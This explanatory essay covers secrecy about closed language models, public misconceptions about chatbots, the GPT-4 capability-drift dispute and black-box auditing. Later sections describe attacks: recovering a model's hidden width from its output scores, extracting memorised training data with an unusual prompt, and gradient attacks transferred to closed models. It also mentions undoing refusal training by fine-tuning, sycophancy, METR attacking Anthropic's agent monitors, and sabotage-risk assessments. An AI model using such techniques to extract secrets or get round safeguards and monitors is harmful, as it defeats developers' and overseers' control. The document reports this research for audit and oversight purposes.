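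These numbers would also be useful to a rival. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that extensive tuning isn't feasible for such large training runs, so a competitor who knew what had worked for GPT-4 could skip some expensive experiments. The number of layers is less valuable by itself, since a model's shape has little effect on its prediction error, but a rival who also knew the width could work out the model's size.

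The safety argument is much weaker for these numbers, at least for ordinary misuse. Kahn reported that GPT-4 could help someone find ways to make explosives from household products. A person who wanted that help needed access to GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling, and knowing how many layers the model had would not have helped them.

A better version of the safety argument concerns other developers. Fortune (2023) reported Altman's warning that some of them wouldn't apply the safety limits that OpenAI did. If publishing details of GPT-4 helped a less careful company catch up, secrecy could delay that company and reduce the pressure to race. This is plausible, but it only applies to groups with enough money and hardware to train a comparable model, and OpenAI would mostly want to keep its methods from these same groups for commercial reasons. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the secrecy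 alone whether safety or commercial interest was the deciding reason.

The training data are a harder case. Sutskever told Vincent that "training data is technology", and that OpenAI withheld the data for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. The exact details, including the filters and the weight given to each source, are probably valuable. But OpenAI could have described the languages, the kinds of sources and their approximate shares without revealing all those details, as it largely had for GPT-3.

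Some critics suspected a third motive, which was to avoid legal risk. Developers collect much of their text from the web, a lot of it copyrighted, and several makers of image generators were already facing lawsuits over their training data. Sutskever did not answer when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material. His silence doesn't prove that GPT-4's data included any. Legal risk would explain vagueness about data sources better than safety does, but it wouldn't explain why OpenAI hid the number of layers.

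OpenAI was less secretive about its training method. It confirmed that it had used RLHF, and its researchers discussed parts of the fine-tuning with Kahn. It had also eventually published the method behind text-davinci-002. These disclosures suggest that OpenAI could describe a method in general terms without giving up any advantage it had.

### What the critics wanted to know

Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the data company Nomic AI, complained that OpenAI was disclosing nothing about the contents of GPT-4's training set. His concern was that people need to know what a model has learned from to judge where it might fail, just as they would want to know whether a self-driving car had ever trained in snow. A description of the data would help with this, even without the exact proportions, but the number of layers would not. A developer could also address part of the concern by publishing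 test results from many settings, but those tests can miss situations that nobody thought to include.

Test scores are also harder to interpret without knowing the training data. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had seen a minority of the exam questions during training. It scored each exam with and without those questions and published the lower result. It also found that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, had accidentally got into the training data, and left those results out. These precautions were sensible, but outsiders had to trust OpenAI's search for overlaps between the tests and the training data. Kahn noted that some machine-learning experts were already questioning the exam results.

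William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, accepted that OpenAI had a right to keep its methods secret, but asked how researchers could suggest fixes when the model went wrong. They would need at least the training method, and often the weights. Sutskever conceded some merit in the idea that more people studying a model would learn more about it, and OpenAI gave some academic and research institutions access to its systems.

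In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI also promised to share further details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. That could satisfy an auditor without informing rivals, but OpenAI would choose the auditors. Jess Whittlestone, then head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought that OpenAI's reasons were good but that individual companies shouldn't make these decisions. Whittlestone wanted agreed rules and independent scrutiny. Lawmakers later introduced some disclosure requirements.

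This criticism seems the most convincing because it doesn't require developers to publish every detail. A regulator could ask for a model's size and compute in confidence, while users would get a useful description of its data and training method.

### Google, Anthropic and the open alternatives

Google also began to withhold model sizes. It had published the size of PaLM, its large 2022 model, as 540 billion weights, but its full report on PaLM 2 the following year left the sizes out. The report's abstract, which *PaperGuide* (2026) reproduces, refers only to "various sizes". It describes PaLM 2 as a transformer trained with "a mixture of objectives" and as more compute-efficient than PaLM. Anthropic released its first Claude models in the same month as GPT-4 and didn't publish their sizes either. By the middle of 2023, a customer choosing between the leading American chat models couldn't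 compare even their basic specifications.

Meta took a different approach with LLaMA, a family of language models it released in February 2023. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) gives their sizes as 7 to 65 billion weights. Meta made the weights available to researchers, and Vincent reports that the model leaked online a few weeks before GPT-4 came out. Meta's researchers wrote in *LLaMA* (2023) that they had used only publicly available data and that their model with 13 billion weights outperformed GPT-3.

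LLaMA's results weaken the case for keeping older models secret, because Meta had shown how to beat GPT-3 with a much smaller network and public data. But OpenAI may still have had something to protect in GPT-4. It reported scores of 95.3% for GPT-4 and 84.2% for LLaMA on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

With LLaMA's weights, researchers could run experiments on the model's internals that they couldn't run on ChatGPT. But Meta described the training data without releasing the finished dataset, so researchers couldn't look up whether the model had seen a particular sentence, or when in training it had.

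Pythia, released in April 2023, filled this gap. *Hidden Holes* (2024) describes it as a set of models built for research, with 70 million to 12 billion weights, trained on a public dataset called the Pile. Its makers released the weights, the data and checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved at different points in training. They also fed the data to every model in the same order, according to *Pythia* (2023).

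A researcher can therefore take a passage that a Pythia model reproduces word for word, find where it occurs in the training data, and compare the checkpoints before and after that point. Pythia's developers used the models to study memorisation, gender bias and how a term's frequency in the data affects what a model learns. Researchers can also use Pythia to run a cleaner version of the experiment prompted by text-davinci-002. They can start with one known model, apply supervised fine-tuning to one copy and RLHF to another, and see which copy's answers become more repetitive.

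Such an experiment would still leave some doubt about OpenAI's models, because the largest Pythia model has less than a tenth as many weights as GPT-3 and was not trained as a chat assistant.

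## What users, courts and lawmakers believed about chat models

In the week that OpenAI announced GPT-4 and kept its size secret, 42% of American adults had heard nothing at all about ChatGPT, 39% had heard a little and 18% had heard a lot. Only 11% of all adults had used it for entertainment, 8% to learn something new and 5% for work. These figures are from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 123 Internet Topline* (2023), a survey of 10,701 people between 13 and 19 March.

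Pew asked whether people had heard of ChatGPT, not how they thought it worked, and people can hear a lot about a product, or use it, without understanding it. By February 2026, half of US adults used chatbots and a quarter used them daily, according to Gizmodo's *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society*, which reports on a later Pew survey. In that survey, Pew asked 5,119 adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, and 3% search engines. These answers show only what people associate with AI, and someone who answers "ChatGPT" may still believe that it works like a search engine.

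### Looking up the answer

The Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults in August 2025 and published the full dataset. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analysed the data question by question.

| Subject of the question | Most accurate answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| What chatbots do | Write and answer questions with text: 86% | Play video games: 5%; control robots: 5%; manage spreadsheets: 4% |
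| How AI learns to write | It read huge amounts of text: 39% | Programmers wrote rules: 33%; people typed in answers to millions of questions: 23% |
| What it does when someone asks a question | Guesses which words should come next, from learned patterns: 28% | Looks up the exact answer in a database: 45%; follows a script of prewritten responses: 21%; a human writes each answer: 6% |
| What "hallucination" means | The AI makes things up: 51% | It creates images in its mind: 21%; too many questions overwhelm it: 18% |

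Most people knew what a chatbot is for, but only 28% picked the best description of how it answers, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The four shares add up to 100%, which suggests that people with no opinion had to choose an answer, so some of the 45% who chose the database answer may have held that belief only loosely.

Using chatbots didn't seem to correct the belief that they look up answers in a database. Among regular users, 44% chose that explanation and 27% chose next-word prediction, almost the same as in the whole sample. Frequent users did better on the question of how AI learns to write, perhaps because news stories often mention training data, while nothing on a chatbot's screen shows where an answer comes from.

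All these respondents were American, and the shares could well differ in other countries.

### How good is the right answer?

The 28% chose the most accurate option, but it leaves out a lot. It describes GPT-2 as well as it describes the chat models of 2026, so knowing it doesn't tell a person what a given model can do. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) even lists the idea that these models are "just autocomplete" as a misconception. According to the paper, people who hold this idea confuse the training objective with the finished product, which may include a search engine and other tools, and then dismiss what the product can do.

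The word "guessing" also doesn't describe how the model arrives at its guess. A phone keyboard that counts which word usually follows which is guessing too, but it has nothing like GPT-2 small's circuit for names. Researchers later found evidence that larger models sometimes plan several words ahead.

The database answer has some truth in it. Many chatbots could search the web by August 2025, and some respondents may have had this in mind. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), which uses a jigsaw puzzle to teach people about AI, explains that these searches happen outside the model, and that the model's answer may not match the search result. Models can also reproduce passages of their training text word for word, but even then they don't consult a stored list of questions and answers.

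*PatchLens* (2026), a study that adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, has a better test question. Respondents choose the reason why a chatbot that can't search the web confidently cites a court case that doesn't exist. One wrong option is that the model retrieved the wrong entry from its database. The right one is that it produced the false statement the same way it produces true ones. Knowing this is more useful than knowing the phrase "next-word prediction", because a user who understands it can see that a fluent, specific answer may still be false.

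### An invented precedent and a classroom accusation

In 2023, Roberto Mata was suing the airline Avianca in a New York federal court over an injury from a serving cart. On 1 March, his lawyers filed a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who had done the research, told the court that he had thought ChatGPT was a kind of super search engine and hadn't realized it could invent cases.

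This would have been a reasonable assumption about a real search engine, since a legal database returns no results when it contains no suitable decision. A chat model will often still produce text that looks like a suitable decision, because its training has made such text a likely continuation of the request. Citations are especially easy to imitate because they follow a fixed format of party names, volume, page, court and year.

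Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the decisions cited in the brief. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and the reply was yes. When the judge, P. Kevin Castel, ordered copies, Mata's lawyers handed in more text from ChatGPT. In June, Castel fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000. The false belief explains the original brief better than what came after. Castel made clear that he would have seen the matter differently if the lawyers had promptly admitted the problem instead of standing by the decisions after others questioned them.

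In the other case, in May 2023, an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted students' essays into ChatGPT, asked whether it had written them, and accused students based on the replies. The instructor told the class that each essay had gone through this check twice. The university later said that nobody had failed the course or missed graduation because of it, and that it had cleared several students. One student admitted using ChatGPT during the course.

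The false belief here was that ChatGPT could recognise or remember its own writing. A model's weights don't change when people use it, and when someone pastes in an essay, its only input is the text of that conversation. OpenAI may have had a record of a student's earlier chat, but the model had no access to it. Repeating the check added very little information, because both replies came from the same weights and nearly the same prompt.

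Schwartz and the instructor both used ChatGPT to check its own output. *PatchLens* includes a question about this, in which a chatbot gives 99% as its confidence in a wrong fact. The correct answer is that the "99%" is generated text, like the rest of the sentence.

### Feelings and intentions

The Texas instructor treated ChatGPT as a witness with a memory. Many people go further and think that chat models may have experiences.

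In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, a Google engineer claimed that LaMDA, the company's internal chat system, was sentient because it could apparently discuss emotions, morality and self-awareness. Google and the scientific community rejected the claim, according to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*. The article also cites a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming in which most of the US participants attributed at least some consciousness to large language models. People more familiar with AI systems attributed more.

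That last finding counts against the view that such beliefs come from inexperience. But it is a correlation, and it has at least two possible explanations. Long conversations may make a model seem more like a person, or people who already see it that way may talk to it more.

The size of these majorities also depends on which answers researchers count as belief. In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025), 123 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that AI could have subjective consciousness. Only 11 chose 1, "completely unlikely", so more than 90% thought it at least somewhat possible. But someone who chose 2 probably wouldn't agree that ChatGPT has feelings, and the question was about what AI *could* experience.

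Survey results also depend on definitions. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) defined sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering, and repeated the definition on every page of the survey that used the word. Having intentions is different from being sentient, since people readily say that a chess program "wants" to take a queen. Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* reports that 37% of 353 US adults in September 2025 thought their main AI assistant probably or definitely had intentions, while 47% thought not and 16% weren't sure. The margin of error was 6.8 points, so it isn't certain that more people doubted this than believed it.

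Some of the impression that a chat model is conscious comes from its style. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites research in which phrases such as "I might be wrong", an emotional tone and references to the model's own past made a model seem much more conscious. A developer can strengthen or weaken all of these features through fine-tuning, so the same underlying model could seem more or less like a person to users.

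Engineers can show that a chat model doesn't look up its answers in a table, but nobody can determine whether it has experiences by inspecting its weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that the opacity of AI systems makes it harder to judge whether they are, or may someday be, sentient. Most experts doubt that current models are.

### A solved problem, according to Andreessen Horowitz

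The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) falsely told lawmakers that AI models were no longer opaque. In an open letter to President Biden in November 2023, the firm acknowledged that advocates of AI safety guidelines often describe models as black boxes, but claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It didn't name the advancements. The firm repeated the sentence in a submission to the British Parliament, and Martin Casado, one of its partners, made the same claim at a US Senate forum, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*.

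Andreessen Horowitz submitted its *written evidence on Large Language Models* to a House of Lords inquiry. The firm used much of it to argue for open-source AI and against "overbearing" regulation, which it thought would weaken the West against China. It argued that academics can't afford to develop large models themselves and would have little part in the field without open ones. That is a good argument about access, but in the disputed sentence the firm also claimed that the solution to the black-box problem ensured "the integrity of open-source code models". Access to a model doesn't ensure its integrity, as the years of work on GPT-2 had shown.

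The sentence also mattered to the argument, because a legislature would have less reason to demand safety testing if anyone could see why a model gives its answers.

Interpretability researchers rejected the claim. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known it was false. Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, also quotes him calling it "massively against the scientific consensus". Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work".

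Casado eventually conceded that the statement wasn't true. So did John Carmack, a well-known programmer who had signed the letter to Biden along with Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI research, and more than a dozen others. Carmack said that he hadn't proofread the letter, and that the sentence was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Lovely's article attacks the firm's campaign against a Californian AI bill, and If Anyone Builds It belongs to a book that warns against building superhuman AI, so neither is a neutral source. But Casado, a partner at the firm, agreed with them that the claim was false. According to If Anyone Builds It, there was no known attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

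Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, partly blamed Anthropic for this idea, arguing that the company had oversold its interpretability results to the public. A month before the letter, Anthropic had reported finding understandable features in a one-layer transformer. Commenters on the post replied that the fault lay with Andreessen Horowitz, because Anthropic's researchers had been open about how much remained unsolved. They seem right that the firm was mainly responsible, since a result on a one-layer model can't fairly be read as a solution for all of AI. But their examples of Anthropic's candour were from May 2024, six months after the letter, so they don't show what lawmakers or investors had heard in 2023. Casper accepted the commenters' point as basically fair but still thought that claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" encouraged the misconception.

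### Does knowing better change how people use chat models?

Mishra suspects that people who believe chatbots take their answers from a database will trust those answers too much. Schwartz's mistake fits this well. But the Searchlight survey didn't measure what people did with chatbots' answers, and it gave no sign that users were more aware of hallucination than non-users. 52% of non-users knew what the term means, compared with 49% of users, a difference too small to be meaningful.

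Experience seems to change how people react to obvious failures. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on nonsensical replies. People with a computer-science background, or who used language models heavily, treated such a reply as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had done it of its own accord, and found it uncanny or frightening. Experience is useful here, but it doesn't help with the kind of error Schwartz missed, which looked like an ordinary citation.

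People may also know what a chat model is and still treat it as something else. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review in which users consistently ascribed beliefs, intentions and goals to systems that they acknowledged didn't have them. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes an experiment in which one group of participants got an explanation of the mechanism instead of a companion framing. They then answered questions that checked their understanding, for example that models use "attention" to take account of context. That is correct and worth knowing, but it doesn't help a user tell a true answer from a false one.

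Excessive trust in chat models may come more from believing they are intelligent than from believing they have feelings. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) compared people's beliefs about a model with their willingness to take its advice. People who rated the model as more intelligent took more of its advice, while those who attributed more experience to it, such as emotions and consciousness, if anything took slightly less. Convincing people that ChatGPT has no feelings might therefore do little to make them check its facts.

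The Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) reports that Americans who scored well on questions about AI were more sceptical of advanced AI and wanted stricter regulation, while low scorers were more willing to rely on AI companies for guidance. Frequent users, people in the tech industry and those who rated their own knowledge as advanced tended to hold views like those of the low scorers. This suggests that people's ratings of their own knowledge are a poor substitute for testing it. The institute campaigns for regulation, and the pattern doesn't show that learning about AI changed anyone's mind.

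The clearest evidence on reliance comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), which first reports how people used ChatGPT for factual questions and how they thought it generated its responses. In a controlled experiment that followed, participants relied more on answers that came with an explanation, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when the answer came with sources. Sources are the more practical of these two remedies, but only if the reader checks them. Schwartz had a list of citations, and searching a legal database for any one of the invented cases would have exposed the problem.

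## What outsiders could check by querying closed models

OpenAI did not release GPT-4's weights or most facts about its training, but paying customers could send the model text and study its replies. In 2023 and 2024, researchers used queries to learn things OpenAI had not meant to reveal, including the width of one of its models. Many people also drew a mostly wrong conclusion about GPT-4's mathematical ability from query results.

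### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

By the summer of 2023, many enthusiasts were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse since its release in March. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm this. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that OpenAI offered through its API. One task was to decide whether a number such as 17,077 is prime. In the study's best-known result, reported in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the March version of GPT-4 answered correctly for 97.6% of 500 numbers, and the June version for only 2.4%.

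All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model could get a perfect score by always answering "prime", or zero by always answering "composite" (not prime), without doing any mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, therefore tried 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and only the default guess had changed.

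Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own and revised the paper. Their counts of right and wrong answers give these figures:

| | Primes right, March → June | Composites right, March → June | All 1,000 right, March → June |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.6% → 2.4% | 70.4% → 99.8% | 84.0% → 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 14.8% → 86.8% | 84.4% → 65.6% | 49.6% → 76.2% |

A model that always gives the same answer would get 50% on this balanced test, and the June version of GPT-4 did about that well. The March version did much better. It recognised 70.4% of the composites, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that it called almost everything prime.

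The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes with no factor below 30, so that a model couldn't get the answer from the last digit. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. The March version could apparently spot easy composites but not hard ones. The collapse from 97.6% to 2.4% was thus an artefact of the test, but GPT-4 did get worse at telling primes from composites when asked this way.

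GPT-4's behaviour may have changed without the model losing an ability. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, which it acquires mostly in pre-training, from its behaviour, which developers regularly change through fine-tuning. The prompt told the model to think step by step, and GPT-4's answers averaged 638 characters in March but 3.9 in June, about the length of "[No]". When Chen and colleagues left out that instruction, the March version's score fell to 59.6%, while the June version got 51.0%. Most of the March version's advantage therefore came from following the instruction. The June version might have done as well as the March version with a different prompt, and no number of failed prompts could rule that out.

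Even the long answers were misleading. The March version's answer for 19,997 listed the primes to try as divisors and then stated, without showing any division, that none of them worked. Readers couldn't tell from the text whether the model had checked anything.

The study's programming test had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the June version added text around its code, which the test counted as a failure even if the code was correct. Still, the added text would have broken a product that fed GPT-4's output straight into another program.

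Outsiders couldn't find out what OpenAI had changed. Slashdot's *Is ChatGPT Getting Worse?* (2023) reports that James Zou said he and his colleagues didn't know how the architecture or training data differed. OpenAI denied having degraded the model, but conceded in a blog post quoted by the Genetic Literacy Project that performance might have got worse on some tasks. Willison (2023), a software developer who doubted that GPT-4 had declined, thought the missing release notes might matter more than whether it had. A short list of changes from OpenAI would have settled much of the argument. The experiment was also hard to repeat later because OpenAI kept old versions available for only a few months.

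### Measuring a hidden width

Outsiders can work out some properties of a model exactly from its output. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) measured the width of models this way, although OpenAI had kept their design secret.

A transformer's last matrix turns the final vector, which has only as many numbers as the model is wide, into scores for a much larger vocabulary. Imagine a tiny model with a width of two and a vocabulary of five words. Its final vector consists of two numbers, *a* and *b*, and its matrix turns them into five scores:

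| | cat | dog | sun | rain | tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the model computes the score | a | b | a + b | a − b | 2a + b |
| Prompt 1 (a = 3, b = 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Prompt 2 (a = 1, b = 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| Prompt 3 (a = 5, b = 5) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 15 |

An outsider sees the five scores for each prompt but not *a*, *b* or the formulas. They can still notice that the row of scores for prompt 3 equals the row for prompt 1 plus twice the row for prompt 2. Any fourth prompt will also give a mixture of the first two rows, because only *a* and *b* vary between prompts. Each row is a point in five-dimensional space, but all the points lie on one plane through the origin. The rank is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a mixture of the others. Here it is two, which is the width of the model.

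The same reasoning works for a width in the thousands, as long as there are more rows of scores than the model's width. The rank is only a lower limit on the width, because a model might not use all its dimensions. Carlini and colleagues tried the method on open-weight models, whose widths they could look up. They got 8,192 for the largest LLaMA model, which was correct, and 2,047 for a Pythia model with a width of 2,048. For GPT-2 small they got 757 instead of 768, because at ordinary numerical precision its final vectors varied in only 757 directions.

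They then tested OpenAI's models, with the company's approval. Two older ones, ada and babbage, had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. The researchers recovered the whole final matrix of each for less than $20, though only up to a change of coordinates, since different matrices can produce the same scores. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, for less than $200. OpenAI confirmed the number and asked them not to publish it. In the same month, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently estimated the model's width at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

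A standard model has roughly 12 × layers × width² weights, so a model 4,096 wide has about 201 million per layer. It would have 6.4 billion weights with 32 layers and 19.3 billion with GPT-3's 96 layers, and it would need about 870 layers to reach GPT-3's 175 billion. So if gpt-3.5-turbo had a standard design, it was almost certainly much smaller than GPT-3. A model that uses only part of its weights for each token could be a good deal larger, and the width doesn't show which kind gpt-3.5-turbo was.

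OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them, which made such measurements harder or more expensive. A developer can also disguise a model's width, as the researchers showed by altering GPT-2 small to appear 1,024 dimensions wide. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) adds that the scores can overstate how many dimensions carry content if the model has a narrower layer further down. OpenAI's confirmation was therefore stronger evidence than the measurement alone.

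Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to get past the final layer, whose matrix has only about 0.35% of the weights in GPT-3. Each model also has its own plane of possible scores, and Finlayson and colleagues showed that this plane can be used to identify which model produced an output and to detect some kinds of update. Chen and colleagues had to infer from GPT-4's answers that the model had changed.

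### Test questions in the training data

Querying a model gives less clear evidence about its training data. Researchers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, but these scores mean little if a model has already seen the questions. For example, a model that would otherwise answer 60% of a 1,000-question benchmark correctly will score 72% if it remembers the answers to 300 of the questions from its training data. This problem is called contamination, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed it among three hard problems in evaluating language models.

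OpenAI could publish separate scores for GPT-3's contaminated questions because it could search the model's training data. Nobody outside the company could search GPT-4's training data to do the same.

Test questions can also enter a model's training data after its release. In 2023, OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on text that people typed into the ChatGPT website, though not on text sent through its API. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, collected 255 papers about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that 212 had properly tested the models. Researchers had used the website in 90 of those 212 papers (42%), giving OpenAI about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks, in some cases with the correct answers. Much of this happened before OpenAI opened the ChatGPT API in March 2023, but some researchers were still using the website in September.

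The figure of 4.7 million describes what OpenAI could have trained on, and nobody outside the company knows what it did train on. Balloccu and colleagues may have overcounted by assuming that a paper used the whole dataset unless it mentioned taking a sample. They may also have undercounted, because when several papers used different amounts of one dataset, they counted only the largest amount.

Researchers can look for contamination by asking a model to recite a benchmark. A model that recites it word for word has almost certainly seen the text. Failure to recite it is very weak evidence that the model hasn't seen it, because some services block output that closely matches their training data, and a model can benefit from having seen a question without being able to recite it.

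Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, showed that a chat model can have memorised text that standard extraction methods miss. Those methods got almost no memorised text out of ChatGPT, which made it look about 50 times more private than any earlier model. The team then found an unusual kind of prompt that made ChatGPT stop responding in its usual chat style. With this prompt, it produced memorised text 150 times as often, and they recovered more than ten thousand passages for about $200. They told OpenAI in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing.

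To check that the passages were real, the researchers assembled nine terabytes of public web text and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. They chose this length after looking for accidental matches in news articles written later than the datasets and finding none longer than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations.

Matches this long are very good evidence that ChatGPT was trained on those passages, but they don't show what else was in its training data. Without the dataset to search, a company could confirm that its own documents were included only if it happened to find a prompt that made ChatGPT reproduce them.

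### Four levels of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) based much of their case in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* on how little it proves when an auditor's prompts expose no problem. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a million. An auditor who tries 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing it, and would need about three million for a 95% chance. Auditors don't choose prompts at random, but they can be wrong about where to look.

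Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can test |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and reads outputs | Scores on test questions; attempts to provoke failures, by hand or by automated search |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as token probabilities or some activations | The same, with searches that the probabilities guide |
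| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune the model | What the model represents internally; the strongest attacks; abilities that training has hidden |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, deployment details and internal test results | What the model learned from; how the developer made decisions and dealt with problems it found |

An auditor can have either the weights or outside-the-box access, such as documents, without the other. By these definitions, the researchers who measured gpt-3.5-turbo's width relied on grey-box access, because their main method used token probabilities. OpenAI later restricted that access.

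Gradients are numbers that show how a small change in the input or the weights would change a model's output. A program can use them to find changes to a prompt that bring the model closer to a harmful answer, rather than guessing. Outsiders couldn't get gradients from closed models, but they partly got around this by developing attacks on open-weight models and trying the same prompts on closed ones. Casper and colleagues note that this produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. An auditor with white-box access could develop attacks directly on the closed model, without relying on them to carry over from another.

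Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model doesn't show. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the knowledge often remains, and further training on a small number of harmful examples can make the model use it again. The same kind of test could have helped in the argument about primes. If a little fine-tuning had made the June version of GPT-4 work step by step again, and its score had recovered, this would have been good evidence that the model had kept the ability.

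White-box access also lets auditors use interpretability tools. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor may worry that a model adapts its answers to the user's politics. Comparing its answers to conservatives and liberals can reveal this, but finding no difference on a few hundred prompts doesn't rule it out. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model is less likely to be adapting its answers.

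This evidence depends on the quality of the classifier, which might miss information that the model stores in some other form. Even if the classifier succeeds, that doesn't show that the model uses the information in its answers.

Black-box access also makes it hard for auditors to tell which part of a product they are testing. A chatbot may refuse a request because of how its developer trained the model, or because a separate filter blocked the reply. If the filter was responsible, the model might answer the same request when someone runs it without the filter.

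Some problems are easier to find in the data and documents than in the model. Researchers who searched widely used public training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked. If an auditor knows that a developer used a narrow group to rate a model's answers, the auditor can look for biases that group might introduce. An auditor who has read the developer's own test results can also spend time on something else.

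### Leaks, secrets and imperfect tools

The usual objection to giving auditors more access is that they might leak the model or the company's methods. Leaked weights are a serious concern, because anyone with a copy could run the model without its safeguards. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's computers without being able to copy the weights. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company. Casper and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites.

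Casper and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to design an interface that is both flexible enough for auditors and safe. Some combinations of weights and activations would let an auditor reconstruct parts of the model. The work on gpt-3.5-turbo's width supports this worry, since two API settings that looked harmless had exposed a layer.

Trade secrets are harder to protect with technology, because an auditor can remember a good idea and use it elsewhere. Casper and colleagues respond that financial auditors routinely handle confidential information under contracts and professional rules, and that AI companies take a bigger risk with their own researchers, whom competitors regularly try to hire. This seems right, although they concede that companies may have less control over auditors than over employees unless the law helps.

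METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, also has its own rules for confidential information, which it sorts into six levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename, according to METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026).

A better objection, that auditors wouldn't learn much from the weights, applies to only one of the tools in the table, interpretability. In early 2024, researchers could explain only small parts of what a language model computes, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability methods were imperfect and that nobody had thoroughly analyzed a large model. But an auditor can fine-tune a model, attack it with gradients or search its training data without understanding its computations.

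*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) recommends black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it works for every kind of model, carries less risk than stronger access and measures how the system would behave in practice. An auditor who studied only the weights could miss how filters, search tools and hidden instructions affect the finished product.

In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim has some merit for source code, which contains none of the values that a network learned in training, but it doesn't justify denying auditors the weights or the data.

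### What evaluators could see in 2025 and 2026

As far as Casper and colleagues knew in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading closed models had worked with only black-box access and a few summary documents. A handful of organisations have since gained much more access, mostly by agreement with the companies they evaluate and to a lesser extent through law.

METR started with documents, publishing a review in October 2025 of a report in which Anthropic had assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. It had more evidence for later reviews. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists evidence from an earlier review: a version of Anthropic's report that included five passages withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic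 uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities that chatting with Claude would not have revealed.

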